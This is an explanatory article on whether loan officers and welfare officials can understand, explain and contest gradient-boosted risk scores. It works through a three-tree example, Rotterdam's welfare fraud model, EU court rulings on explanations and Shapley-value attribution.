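# Can officials understand gradient-boosted scores well enough to explain and challenge them?

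## What is a gradient-boosted score, and can a person follow one?

A gradient-boosted score is the output of a statistical model that adds up the results of many small decision trees. Lenders use these scores to estimate how likely an applicant is to default on a loan, and benefits agencies use them to select people for fraud checks or reviews. Often an official (a loan officer, caseworker, investigator, or someone who handles complaints and appeals) uses the score to make or review the decision. Officials are supposed to be able to explain why a score is high and overrule it when it is wrong. How realistic that is depends a good deal on what is inside the model.

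### Trees, leftover errors and log-odds

A decision tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions about one person. Each question compares one feature, meaning one input to the model, such as the number of missed payments, with a cut-off. The answer sends the person left or right to the next question until they reach a leaf, an end point that holds a number. *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (Nadel and Wettenstein, 2025) formally defines a tree as having exactly one path from the root, where the questions start, to any given leaf, so reading a tree for one person means following one path.

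Anyone can read a tree with three or four questions, but such trees predict rather badly. The Stanford lecture slides *Tree-based Methods* give ease of interpretation as the advantage of trees and accuracy as their weakness. This weakness is the usual reason for combining many trees. Friedman (2001), in *Greedy Function Approximation*, says trees are inaccurate because a single tree can produce only a few coarse steps, and a large one is unstable, so its structure is a poor guide to the data.

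Boosting is one way to combine trees, and Friedman's paper set out the general method. It starts with the same guess for everybody, fits a small tree to the error that remains, adds the tree's output to the guess, and repeats. Earlier trees stay unchanged as new ones are added.

When the outcome is yes or no, as with default, the model adds the tree outputs on the log-odds scale. If the probability of default is p, the odds are p/(1 − p) and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 27% is about −1.0 and 12% is about −2.0. The model uses this scale because a sum of tree outputs can be any number, while a probability has to stay between 0 and 1. After adding, it converts the total s to a probability with p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). (Friedman's formulas use half the log-odds, which halves the leaf values but doesn't change the probabilities.) The remaining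 error for a past borrower is 1 if they defaulted or 0 if they repaid, minus the model's current probability.

As an example, an invented lender has records of 1,500 past borrowers, of whom 180 (12%) defaulted, so everyone starts with a score of −2.0. Of the 500 borrowers with at least one missed payment, 145 defaulted, which is 85 more than the 60 predicted by a flat 12% rate. Of the other 1,000, only 35 defaulted, 85 fewer than the predicted 120. A first tree that splits on missed payments can partly correct these errors.

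A leaf's value is its shortfall divided by the sum of p(1 − p) over the borrowers in that leaf. *XGBoost* (Chen and Guestrin, 2016), the paper behind a popular free software package for boosting, gives the general form of this rule, which has an optional penalty in the denominator that is zero here. The first leaf's value is 85/(500 × 0.12 × 0.88), or about 1.6, and the second's is −85/(1,000 × 0.12 × 0.88), or about −0.8.

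Before adding each tree, the model multiplies its leaf values by a learning rate, a fraction fixed in advance. With a learning rate of 0.5, the two leaves become 0.8 and −0.4. Borrowers with a missed payment now have a score of −1.2, which is a default probability of 23%, but 29% of them actually defaulted. Later trees can reduce this gap of six percentage points by using other features to separate the riskier borrowers in this group from the rest.

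Shrinking each tree's contribution, by lowering the learning rate, requires more trees but can make the model much more accurate. Friedman tried several learning rates on 5,000 simulated cases with ten features. With no shrinkage, the best squared-error model had 15 trees and an error of 0.48, on a scale where the best constant guess scores 1. With a learning rate of 0.06, the best model had 326 trees and an error of 0.32. At the time, Friedman called the success of shrinkage a mystery. It also makes the model harder for a person to follow, since much of the extra accuracy comes from spreading each correction over hundreds of trees.

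### A model small enough to work by hand

Suppose the lender stops after three trees. The whole model then fits in a small table.

| Part of the model | Condition | Adds to the log-odds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | everyone | −2.0 |
| Tree 1 | at least one missed payment | +0.8 |
| | no missed payment | −0.4 |
| Tree 2 | credit use above 70%, with a missed payment | +1.0 |
| | credit use above 70%, no missed payment | +0.2 |
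| | credit use of 70% or less | −0.3 |
| Tree 3 | under two years at current address | +0.3 |
| | two years or more | −0.1 |

Credit use is the share of the available credit that the applicant has drawn. The lender refuses anyone whose total is above −1.0, which corresponds to a 27% chance of default. The lender picks this threshold, which isn't in any of the trees, ideally by weighing the cost of a bad loan against the cost of turning away someone who would have repaid.

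Applicant A has one missed payment, uses 80% of the available credit and has lived at the same address for one year. The sum is −2.0 + 0.8 + 1.0 + 0.3 = 0.1, which converts to a probability of 52.5%, and the lender refuses the application.

Since each feature matters only through one cut-off, there are just eight kinds of applicant, and it is easy to list them all.

| Missed payment | Credit use | Time at address | Log-odds | Probability | Decision |
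| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | above 70% | under 2 years | 0.1 | 52.5% | refuse (applicant A) |
| Yes | above 70% | 2 years or more | −0.3 | 42.6% | refuse |
| Yes | 70% or less | under 2 years | −1.2 | 23.1% | lend |
| Yes | 70% or less | 2 years or more | −1.6 | 16.8% | lend |
| No | above 70% | under 2 years | −1.9 | 13.0% | lend |
| No | above 70% | 2 years or more | −2.3 | 9.1% | lend |
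| No | 70% or less | under 2 years | −2.4 | 8.3% | lend |
| No | 70% or less | 2 years or more | −2.8 | 5.7% | lend |

The difficulty starts with tree 2, which contains an interaction, meaning that the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. High credit use raises the log-odds by 1.3 for someone with a missed payment, such as applicant A (from −0.3 to +1.0), but by only 0.5 for someone without one (from −0.3 to +0.2). So 80% credit use has no single effect on the score, even though the model has only three trees and every number in it is visible.

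Address has a more consistent effect on the total, adding or subtracting the same 0.4 in every row, because it appears alone in its tree. But it never changes a decision, and its effect on the probability still varies. The difference is nearly ten percentage points for applicant A (42.6% against 52.5%) and under three for someone with no missed payment and low use, because the final conversion to a probability makes the same step larger near 50% and smaller near 0 or 100%.

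### Why lenders and agencies use them

Credit files and benefit records are tables, with a row for each person and a column for each feature. They usually mix counts, amounts of money and yes-or-no codes, and contain outliers and many blanks. Trees can handle such data. A tree only compares a value with a cut-off, so, as Friedman points out, replacing a feature with its logarithm changes nothing, and an extremely large value does no more harm than a large one. Irrelevant features also do little harm, because trees don't need to split on them.

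Modellers do not need to fill in missing values before using Chen and Guestrin's software. For each question in each tree, the software learns which branch to send a person down if their value is missing. A blank can therefore change a person's score.

Accuracy is the other attraction. Chen and Guestrin found that 17 of the 29 winning entries described on the blog of the competition site Kaggle in 2015 used XGBoost, while 11 used deep neural networks. The count is old, and the contests rewarded accuracy alone, without requiring entrants to explain a refusal to an applicant.

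It is harder to tell how far banks have moved to boosted trees. *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025), by staff of the European Central Bank (ECB) and two national central banks, reports a strong rise in AI uses among European banks between 2023 and 2024, including credit scoring and fraud detection. The ECB's accompanying annex covers workshops with 13 banks. Ten of them used AI for credit scoring, and those ten were about two thirds of the large supervised banks that reported such a use in production, which implies a total of only about fifteen. The corresponding total for fraud detection works out at nearly forty. The European Banking Authority (EBA)'s *Special topic* on artificial intelligence lists decision trees, regression analysis and neural networks among the methods that most EU banks said they were using in spring 2024, but "decision trees" could cover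 single trees as well as models that combine many.

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) reports that the American credit-scoring company FICO said in a 2011 technical report that it trained its credit models with logistic regression, and cited interpretability as a reason. Logistic regression gives each feature one fixed weight.

### From three trees to five hundred

Lipton's paper also has the most useful test of whether a person can follow a model, which he calls simulatability. A model is transparent in this strictest sense if a person can take its inputs and parameters and work through every calculation to the prediction in reasonable time. The three-tree model passes easily, since it requires only three look-ups and an addition, which take perhaps half a minute with the table at hand.

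"Reasonable" has no agreed definition. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) notes that there is no standard protocol for measuring simulatability. Its survey counted people's correct answers to multiple-choice questions about a formula's output, while an earlier study measured how far people's estimates were from the true output. Lipton accepts that the word is subjective but argues that human limits narrow the range to a few orders of magnitude. Real boosted-tree models are so far beyond that range that the vagueness hardly matters.

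One such model open to inspection is the one Rotterdam used until 2021 to score welfare recipients for fraud risk. The newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained the model file. The model has 315 features and 500 trees, with up to nine questions in each tree. If that limit counts all the questions in a tree, the model contains up to 4,500 questions and 5,000 leaf values. By comparison, the three-tree model has four questions and seven leaves.

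A person can read any one of the 500 trees, since each has at most nine questions and none is much harder than tree 2 above. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) limits the depth of its single decision trees to keep them simulatable. The problem in Rotterdam is the number of trees, not their depth. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) explains that simplicity is not enough, because a person cannot work out a decision in their head from a very large number of simple rules.

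An official could still work through a single score by hand. Lipton observes that the size of a tree can grow much faster than the length of the path any one case takes through it, so simulatability may come in two kinds, one based on the size of the model and the other on the work needed for a single prediction. If a claimant meets three questions per tree on average, the official has to answer 1,500 questions across 500 trees, then add 500 small numbers. At ten seconds per question, the questions alone would take a little over four hours. That is possible but tedious, and no agency would pay for it on every file.

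An official who worked through the trees would end up with only the score, which was already on the screen. They would not know what the score would have been if the claimant were five years older or had one more child, unless they redid every tree in which those features appear. Explaining or challenging a score requires some understanding of how it changes when the facts change. A person can get that for the three-tree model from the table of eight applicants, but with 315 features the same table would have 2^315 rows, a number with 95 digits, even if each feature were a plain yes or no.

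A person doesn't need the full table and could aim only to learn what each feature does alone and which pairs of features interact. The three-tree model has three pairs, and only one of them, missed payments with credit use, interacts. With 315 features there are 315 × 314 / 2 = 49,455 pairs. Two features interact on the log-odds scale only if they sit on the same path in some tree. A tree with nine splits can put at most 36 pairs on its paths, so 500 trees can hold at most 18,000 interacting pairs. The true figure is probably well below that, but even a tenth of it, 1,800 pairs, is more than anyone could keep in mind. Interactions can also involve more than two features. Friedman shows that a tree can produce interactions among as many features as it has leaves minus one. A ten-leaf tree can therefore make the effect of one feature depend on eight others, and 315 features already form more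 than five million groups of three.

Lipton has a second, weaker notion, decomposability, which requires only that each part of the model have an intuitive explanation. A tree's splits can meet this requirement, since "under two years at the address" is plain English, but its leaf values do not. Each leaf holds a correction to the error left by the earlier trees, so the value in tree 300 makes sense only relative to the 299 trees before it. Even in the small model, the −0.3 for low credit use is the correction for low users after tree 1 has accounted for their missed payments, so it shouldn't be read as the effect of low use in general.

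Decomposability also requires that people can understand the features. One feature in Rotterdam's model recorded the language a person spoke, with codes for 265 languages. Many people had the code 0. The city admitted to Lighthouse Reports that it did not understand what 0 meant, and people with that code were overrepresented in the high-risk group.

### What summaries of the whole model leave out

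In the abstract of his 2001 paper, Friedman called boosted trees interpretable. He had two tools in mind, both still in common use. They are called global summaries because each describes the model as a whole, across everyone it scores.

Feature importance is the simpler one. Each time a tree splits on a feature, the split reduces the prediction error. Features are ranked by the sum of these reductions over all the trees, rescaled so that the top feature gets 100. Friedman acknowledged that the argument for this measure was purely heuristic. As partial support, he ran a small simulation with ten features of known strength, and the measure ranked them correctly in all ten trials. But the features in that test, unlike those in welfare files, were unrelated to one another and had no interactions, which made it about the easiest possible case.

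A ranking of this kind is useful for identifying which features a model relies on most. In Rotterdam's own evaluation, age ranked first, with nearly three times the importance of the next feature. An agency that had not expected this would have good reason to investigate. But the ranking does not show whether younger or older people get higher scores. Lighthouse Reports had to run the model with different ages to find that scores fell as age rose. The ranking is also the same for everyone, so an official cannot use it to tell whether age had much effect on a particular person's score.

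Partial dependence plots show whether the average score rises or falls as a feature changes. To draw one for credit use, an analyst sets everyone in the data to 10% use, leaves their other features as they are, runs the model and averages the outputs. The analyst repeats this for 20%, 30% and so on, and plots the averages as a curve.

In the three-tree model, the curve for credit use is flat up to 70% and then jumps. The size of the jump depends on how many borrowers in the data had a missed payment. A third of the invented lender's past borrowers did, so the jump is one third of 1.3 plus two thirds of 0.5, or about 0.77. This average is correct, but it doesn't match any applicant, because the jump is 1.3 for those with a missed payment and 0.5 for everyone else. An official who used the plot to explain applicant A's refusal would understate the effect of credit use by about 40%, giving it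 as 0.77 instead of 1.3.

Whether this matters in practice depends on how much a model's features interact. They interact less in the first of Friedman's two examples than in the second. The first used questionnaires from 9,409 shoppers in the San Francisco Bay Area to predict income from 13 other answers. Trees with only two leaves, which cannot produce interactions, did almost as well as trees with 21 (relative errors of 0.60 and 0.59 with the squared-error method). Friedman notes that in a model built from two-leaf trees, the one-feature plots describe each feature's contribution completely. Restricted boosted models, such as the "explainable boosting machine" that Lighthouse Reports found in use for welfare applications in Amsterdam, build on the same fact.

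Friedman's second example predicted the titanium content of 13,317 garnets from their other chemistry, and two-leaf trees did clearly worse there. A plot of two features at once showed why. The prediction barely depended on either gallium or zirconium when the other was at its lowest, and each mattered more as the other rose. Separate plots would have shown a moderate slope for each element and hidden this pattern. Friedman advised plotting together important features that interact strongly, which is sensible for eleven features, but for Rotterdam's model it would mean choosing well among 49,455 possible plots.

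Lighthouse Reports ran into this problem. Its test for a single feature was close to a partial dependence calculation. For gender, the reporters made two copies of the data, changed everyone to a man in one and a woman in the other, scored both and compared the results. This worked for all 315 features one at a time. The reporters wrote that testing every combination was impossible, so they put together a few profiles from interviews and from the features that had already raised scores on their own. Some of the interactions they found were slight. For example, being a woman added 0.018 to the average score of people with children and 0.022 to that of people without, on a scale from 0 to 1. This is some reassurance about the interaction between gender and having children, but not about the pairs they didn't test.

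Partial dependence plots have a weakness: they set one feature to the same value for everybody, which creates people who do not exist, such as someone over 60 with a young child. The training data contained few such cases, so the model's output for them is close to guesswork, but it is still included in the average that the plot shows.

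## What must an official understand to explain or challenge a score?

An official deals with one person's case at a time, so summaries of the whole model are of limited use. What the official needs to understand depends on whether they have to say how the score arose, show that it is a good enough reason for the decision, or find out whether it is wrong. People tend to call all three tasks "explaining", but an official can succeed at one and fail at the others.

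### Explaining, justifying and contesting

*Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* (Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues, 2026) defines an explanation as a factual account of the process that led to a decision. An explanation succeeds if the recipient understands it. A justification gives reasons why the decision is acceptable.

It is easy to explain why the lender refused Applicant A. One missed payment, 80% credit use and a recent move bring the log-odds to 0.1, and the lender refuses anyone above −1.0. But this explanation doesn't show why the lender should set the cutoff at −1.0, or whether one missed payment is a fair reason to refuse somebody. A good explanation can even undermine a decision. If a Rotterdam official had traced a claimant's high score to a language code that nobody understood, that explanation would have discredited the score.

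Hénin and Le Métayer, whose framework Tajouri and colleagues summarise, tie justification to norms. For example, a lender and a loan applicant might argue about a rule and its purpose. The lender refuses the loan because the applicant's debt-to-income ratio exceeds the 45% limit in its credit policy. The applicant points out that a new permanent job has raised their income. The lender replies that the limit exists to prevent over-indebtedness and has to apply to everyone.

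Boosted trees contain no rules of this kind. The 70% cut-off in tree 2 is there because it reduced the error on past loans, and nobody at the lender decided that 71% was irresponsible. To justify the refusal, an official has to find the norm elsewhere, such as in the lending policy.

Contesting a decision means asking someone with the power to change it to review it. In 2019 the Australian government asked for comments on eight proposed ethical principles for AI, including contestability. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) analysed the 65 published responses that touched on contestability. Most contributors had in mind the existing routes for challenging human decisions, such as an internal review or a complaint to an ombudsman, regulator or court. Before any review can start, the person has to know that there is a decision and a way to contest it, and needs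 enough explanation to judge whether contesting it is worthwhile. The contributors saw explanation as necessary but said little about what it should contain.

The government's draft principle would have let people contest the "use or output of the algorithm". Many respondents wanted people to be able to contest the features, the training data, the decision rules and the part played by any human as well. Several doubted that individuals could manage such challenges, and some pointed out that discrimination is hard to see from a single case. Most of the responses came from universities and companies, so they are better evidence of what institutions expect than of what claimants or borrowers want.

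Lyons and colleagues also cite a distinction that an official could easily miss. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano separate recourse, which tells a person what to change to get a different result, from an appeal against a decision based on faulty or incomplete data. Recourse assumes that the decision was correct. If an applicant was turned down because their file wrongly includes someone else's missed payment, advice to pay down a credit card is little use to them.

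An appeal can also dispute what correct data implies about an applicant. Kolarova and Schmude (2025) argue in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* that contesting a decision requires knowing its rationale as well as how the system works. Suppose applicant A missed the payment while in hospital and has paid on time ever since. To argue that this missed payment is weak evidence about future payments, A has to know why the lender counts missed payments, and so does the official hearing the argument.

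Philosophers disagree about whether people are owed an explanation. Some hold that a sufficiently accurate system needs none, because what matters is that fewer people get wrong decisions. Others say people have a claim to reasons whatever the outcomes, since without reasons they cannot speak up for themselves. Muralidharan and Savulescu accept goals such as contestability and procedural fairness but argue that transparency, meaning opening the algorithm to inspection, is a poor way to reach them. They prefer "justifiability", an algorithm's ability to help people understand why its decision is correct.

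The argument from accuracy is stronger than it may look, because an error rate measured on ordinary files already includes the effects of bad data, and officials who override scores can add mistakes of their own. But a lender with an accurate model can still check its inputs. If applicant A's missed payment is a clerical error, the score will be as high as if A had really missed the payment. An official who knows how much this input mattered can correct the case without making any other case worse. So explanations can be worth having for their effect on outcomes alone, if officials actually use them to catch errors.

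### Five questions about one file

An official who has to explain, justify and review scores should be able to answer five questions about any of them.

| Question | Mainly needed for | Where the answer comes from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Are the inputs right? | contesting | the person and the original records |
| Which inputs moved the score, and how far? | explaining | the model, once someone has chosen a comparison |
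| What would have changed the outcome? | explaining, contesting | the model and the threshold, plus facts about what the person can change |
| How often is the model wrong for people like this? | justifying, contesting | records of what happened in past cases |
| Does the rule being applied allow this as a reason? | justifying, contesting | law and policy |

**Are the inputs right?** The three trees can't show whether applicant A's missed payment was recorded by mistake, so the official has to check the account history or ask the applicant. If there was no missed payment, the log-odds fall to −1.9 and the lender should lend. It should also lend if the card's limit went up last month and credit use is really 65%, which gives −1.2. If the applicant has really lived at the address for four years, the total is −0.3 and the refusal stands. An official short of time should check the payment and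 the credit use first. They needn't check whether use is 80% or 95%, because the model treats the two alike. They should also look for blank fields, which can change a score.

**Which inputs moved the score, and how far?** The model alone does not settle this, because the answer depends on how interactions between inputs are counted. Changing one thing about applicant A at a time gives 2.0 on the log-odds scale for the missed payment, 1.3 for credit use and 0.4 for address, a total of 3.7. But an applicant with none of these three marks against them scores −2.8, only 2.9 below applicant A. The extra 0.8 arises because this method counts the interaction in tree 2 twice, once with the missed payment and once with credit use.

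Attribution methods credit each feature with a share of one person's score. Before they can produce a number for applicant A, someone has to decide how to divide that 0.8 and whom to compare A with. The comparison matters because if the other applicant also missed a payment, the missed payment accounts for none of the difference between their scores.

**What would have changed the outcome?** Applicant A's log-odds would have had to fall by at least 1.1 to reach the threshold. Credit use of 70% or less would have lowered them by 1.3, and having no missed payment would have lowered them by 2.0. Either change alone would have been enough, but a longer stay at the address would not.

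Which of these changes applicant A can make depends on A's circumstances. Nobody can undo a missed payment, but if the card has a limit of €5,000 and A has drawn €4,000, repaying €500 brings credit use down to 70%. The official should remember that this describes the model's behaviour, because the score would improve just as much if A borrowed the €500 from a friend and still owed the same amount in total.

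**How often is the model wrong for people like this?** Evidence that applicant A would have repaid doesn't show that the score is wrong. A 52.5% probability of default implies that 47 or 48 out of every 100 such applicants would repay, and the lender has chosen to refuse them all. It is more useful to ask whether people like A default at some other rate, which only past cases can show.

Suppose the lender's records contain 40 borrowers with the same three answers as applicant A, and 14 of them defaulted. The model predicts 21 defaults. If that were accurate, 14 or fewer would occur only about one time in fifty, so the score is probably too high for this group. The official would have good grounds to distrust the score but not to reverse the refusal, because the observed default rate of 35% is still above the 27% threshold.

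Such records may stop growing once the model is in use. If the lender refuses everyone like applicant A, it never learns how many of them would have repaid. The official also has to decide which applicants are similar to A. If A is self-employed, the relevant comparison may be with other self-employed borrowers, but the model doesn't include employment type.

An official must know whether the rule being applied allows a particular reason to be used. A missed payment can be real and have a large effect on the score and still be something the lender may not use. Under paragraph 31 of Germany's federal data protection act, which appears in the judgment printed with Noguera's *Introductory Note to Case C-634/21, OQ v. Land Hessen (C.J.E.U.)*, a lender may use a credit agency's score that counts an unpaid debt only if the debt meets one of five conditions. One is a final court judgment. Another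 requires that the debtor has received at least two written notices, the first at least four weeks earlier, has been warned that a credit agency might take the debt into account, and has not disputed the debt. If applicant A disputed the bill and none of the other conditions applied, the official would have to disregard a score that counted it.

The same paragraph forbids scores based only on address data and requires lenders to tell people beforehand if a score uses any. An official would need a lawyer's advice on whether "under two years at current address" counts as address data, and on whether paragraph 31 is itself valid, since the German court that heard the case seriously doubted that it was compatible with EU law.

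Software with access only to the model can help with the second question and most of the third, but it can't answer the other three.

### What the EU's top court has required

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) makes parts of this list legal rights. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. If an organisation relies on the contract or consent exception, it must at least let people obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

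In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) narrowed the gap left by the word "solely", which seemed to exclude any case in which an official signs off the result. A bank had refused a woman a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but it called the inputs and their weights a trade secret. It also said that its clients made the actual decisions. Noguera notes that a bank employee had made the final decision. The CJEU nevertheless held that producing the score was itself an automated decision where the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court, a low score led banks to refuse the loan in almost all cases.

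Part of the CJEU's reasoning was practical. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would not have to explain the score, and the bank generally could not, because it would not have the information. A loan officer using a score bought from an agency also lacks that information, and so cannot answer the second and third questions from the bank's own files.

The ruling concerned a score that one company supplied to another. Applicant A's lender calculates its own score, and its loan officers could argue that they make the decision themselves. It is unsettled how far the ruling applies to such cases, but the argument must be weaker if the officers rarely decide against the score. Noguera expects the ruling to affect health, insurance, housing and employment as well.

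The main judgment on what an explanation must contain is the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). The case began when an Austrian operator refused a customer, CK, a phone contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The firm told her that it had given equal weight to certain socio-demographic data, but the information it sent her suggested that her credit standing was very good. In 2019 an Austrian court ruled that the firm had not explained enough, and a second court later had to decide exactly what it had to disclose.

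That second court appointed an expert, who said CK should get the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her on each factor and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. So that she could check this information, the expert also wanted the firm to provide a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. For the three-tree model, the formula and intervals would amount to the table of trees, but for a model like Rotterdam's they would run to thousands of leaf values.

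The CJEU held that CK was entitled to an explanation, in a concise and intelligible form, of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula, such as an algorithm, nor a detailed description of every step would be concise and intelligible enough. The Court reasoned that the right exists because people need to understand the reasons for a decision before they can respond to it or contest it. It also held that the complexity of a system does not relieve the organisation of its duty to explain, so a lender whose model has 500 trees has the same obligation as one whose model has three, even though the larger model is harder to explain.

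The judgment is most specific about "what if" information. The CJEU said the Austrian court could find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. For applicant A, one or two sentences would be enough: "We would have granted the loan if your credit use had been 70% or less, or if you had not missed a payment. More time at your address would not have made a difference." An official can read this from the table of eight applicants, but with 315 features they would need software to find which changes would alter the result.

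National courts still have to decide whether such a statement is enough in a given case. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the CJEU's press release about the judgment, says only that it "could in particular be appropriate". The press release also describes the basic duty slightly more broadly than the corresponding passage in the English text of the judgment. That passage requires that people can understand which of their data the system used, and the press release adds how it used them. If the duty covers only which data the system used, a list of inputs might satisfy much of it. The broader reading, under which an official also needs some account of how the system used the data, seems more likely because the judgment elsewhere requires an explanation of the procedure and principles.

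The words "actually applied" also matter because CK's case raised the possibility that she had seen one profile while the phone company had acted on another. If so, the CJEU held, Dun & Bradstreet must explain how it arrived at the profile the company used. Explanation software could create a similar mismatch. One common method, LIME, fits a simple model to the complex model's outputs for cases close to the person's and then reports the simple model's weights. Tajouri and colleagues caution that such an explanation reflects the simple model's behaviour near that one case and not necessarily the original model's logic. An official who passed it on could be explaining a procedure that nobody applied. This is an inference from the CJEU's wording, because the court did not consider such methods.

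Trade secrecy remains a partial obstacle. A firm that claims trade secrecy must now give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the firm's interests against the person's and decides how much the person may see. The judgment held that an Austrian rule generally denying access in such cases was incompatible with the GDPR. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR (2025)*, a legal commentary, welcomes the judgment as a first step but notes that consumers still have no direct right to learn how an agency weights their data.

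The two judgments support some of the five questions better than others. The first has firm support, since people may see their data and have errors corrected. The second and third fall under the duty to explain. On the fourth, the GDPR's preamble says that organisations should minimise the risk of errors, but neither judgment entitles a person to know how often a model is wrong for people like them. On the fifth, Tajouri and colleagues point out that the GDPR has no explicit requirement to justify a decision, as opposed to explaining it.

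*The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025) provides a little evidence on how well existing explanation methods meet these rules. The study showed legal experts several kinds of explanation for an automated credit decision, including Shapley-based feature contributions and comparisons with similar applicants who got a different result. It collected nine valid questionnaires and held six interviews. The experts found the explanations hard to understand and short of information, and thought compliance with the GDPR depended largely on whether an explanation helped people exercise their rights. The study could not conclude that any one method complied. The sample was very small and consisted of lawyers and legal scholars, not loan officers, though specialists in AI and law would probably cope better than most readers.

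### When an official makes the decision

The EU's AI Act addresses the official's own understanding more directly. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Those people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on that output, and disregard or reverse it. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing creditworthiness and eligibility for public benefits, though the creditworthiness entry exempts systems that detect financial fraud.

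Article 86 gives people affected by a decision a right to an explanation from the organisation that made it. The right covers decisions based on a high-risk system's output, so it still applies when a loan officer signs off the decision. The organisation must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. For applicant A, that would include how the loan officer used the score, which can't be learned by analysing the trees.

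Officials cannot yet rely on Article 14. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026, reports that an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring and to 2 August 2028 for other high-risk systems. It is less clear whether the delay affects Article 86, which is in a separate part of the Act, on remedies. In the meantime, the GDPR applies in full.

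Public bodies also have an older duty to give reasons, which doesn't depend on how much of a decision is automated. In the United States, the constitution bars states from depriving people of liberty or property without due process, which generally includes a chance to contest the decision. Lyons and colleagues cite reports by the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, that states using algorithms have violated this requirement many times. Some people received no notice of a decision, while others got an inadequate explanation or too little information about how to appeal.

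The Dutch Council of State, the country's highest general administrative court, applied the duty to software in May 2017. Authorities had used a program called AERIUS, which calculates nitrogen deposits, in granting permits for farms near protected nature areas. The court warned that partly automated decisions can be a black box to the people affected and leave them at a disadvantage in court. It required the government to publish the choices, data and assumptions behind the program in full, in good time and without being asked, so that people could challenge them.

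AERIUS calculates a physical quantity from stated assumptions, and the people responsible for it can defend each one. Boosted trees are harder to defend. An agency can publish its choice of features, training data and threshold, but the fitting procedure, rather than an official, sets the cut-offs and leaf values in the trees. A benefits agency may also argue that selecting somebody for a fraud check is not yet a decision, and that it owes reasons only if it later stops the benefit. Those reasons will be the investigator's findings, which may not include the score that started the investigation.

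## What does a Shapley value say about one person's score?

Shapley values give a rule for dividing up the effect of interactions, but someone still has to choose whom to compare applicant A with. Here the comparison is with applicant B, who has no missed payments, uses 40% of the available credit and has lived at the same address for five years. B's log-odds of default are −2.8, a probability of 5.7%, and A's are 0.1, so the gap to explain is 2.9.

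The rule comes from game theory, where the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out in 1953 how to divide a joint payoff among players when each player's contribution depends on who else takes part. Researchers later applied his rule to predictions, treating the features as the players and the score as the payoff. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) showed that six earlier methods, including LIME and three based on Shapley's rule, all explain a prediction as a sum of one number per feature. They also introduced their own version, SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which shares its name with the free software that many modellers now use to explain scores.

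### Turning applicant B into applicant A

We can change applicant B's details into A's one at a time, crediting each change in the score to the feature that changed. Where features interact, the credit each one gets depends on the order of the changes. Shapley's solution is to average each feature's credit over every possible order.

The model adds up the outputs of its trees, so Shapley values can be calculated one tree at a time. Tree 1 uses only missed payments. It gives A +0.8 and B −0.4, so the missed payment gets the difference, 1.2. Tree 3 uses only time at address. It gives A +0.3 and B −0.1, so time at address gets 0.4.

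Tree 2 gives B −0.3 and A +1.0, a gap of 1.3. It uses two features, and we can change them in either order.

| Order of changes | Tree 2 output at each step | To missed payment | To credit use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Missed payment, then credit use | −0.3, −0.3, +1.0 | 0 | 1.3 |
| Credit use, then missed payment | −0.3, +0.2, +1.0 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Average | | 0.4 | 0.9 |

When the missed payment is added first, it gets nothing, because tree 2 gives −0.3 to everyone with low credit use whether or not they missed a payment. Credit use then gets the whole 1.3. When high credit use is added first, it raises the output by 0.5, and the missed payment adds the other 0.8.

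Across the three trees, the missed payment gets 1.2 + 0.4 = 1.6, credit use gets 0.9 and time at address gets 0.4, for a total of 2.9.

Changing one thing about A at a time gave 2.0, 1.3 and 0.4, which add up to 0.8 too much. Starting from B instead gives 1.2, 0.5 and 0.4, which add up to 0.8 too little. The Shapley values are halfway between the two sets because they split the interaction equally between the two features involved.

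An equal split is a convention, but people seem to find it natural. In *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) showed 34 people a decision tree in which only a person with both a fever and a cough was at risk of a disease. They asked how much of a 60-point rise in risk was due to each symptom. The most common answer was 30 points each. A smaller group gave more to the symptom tested first, and a still smaller group gave more to the other. The participants were members of the public recruited online, not officials, and the tree had only two questions, so the result supports little beyond the splitting rule.

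### The formula and the conditions behind it

For any number of features, the formula is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The symbol φᵢ (phi) is the Shapley value of feature i, and d is the number of features, here three. S is a set of features, possibly empty, that doesn't include i, and |S| is the number of features in it. Σ means adding up the expression for every such set. An exclamation mark after a number means multiplying all the whole numbers from 1 up to it, so 3! is 6, and 0! counts as 1.

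The term v(S) is the score of a mixed applicant, who has A's values for the features in S and B's values for the rest. S ∪ {i} is the same set with feature i added. The second bracket is the change in score when feature i switches from B's value to A's. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the features in S come before i.

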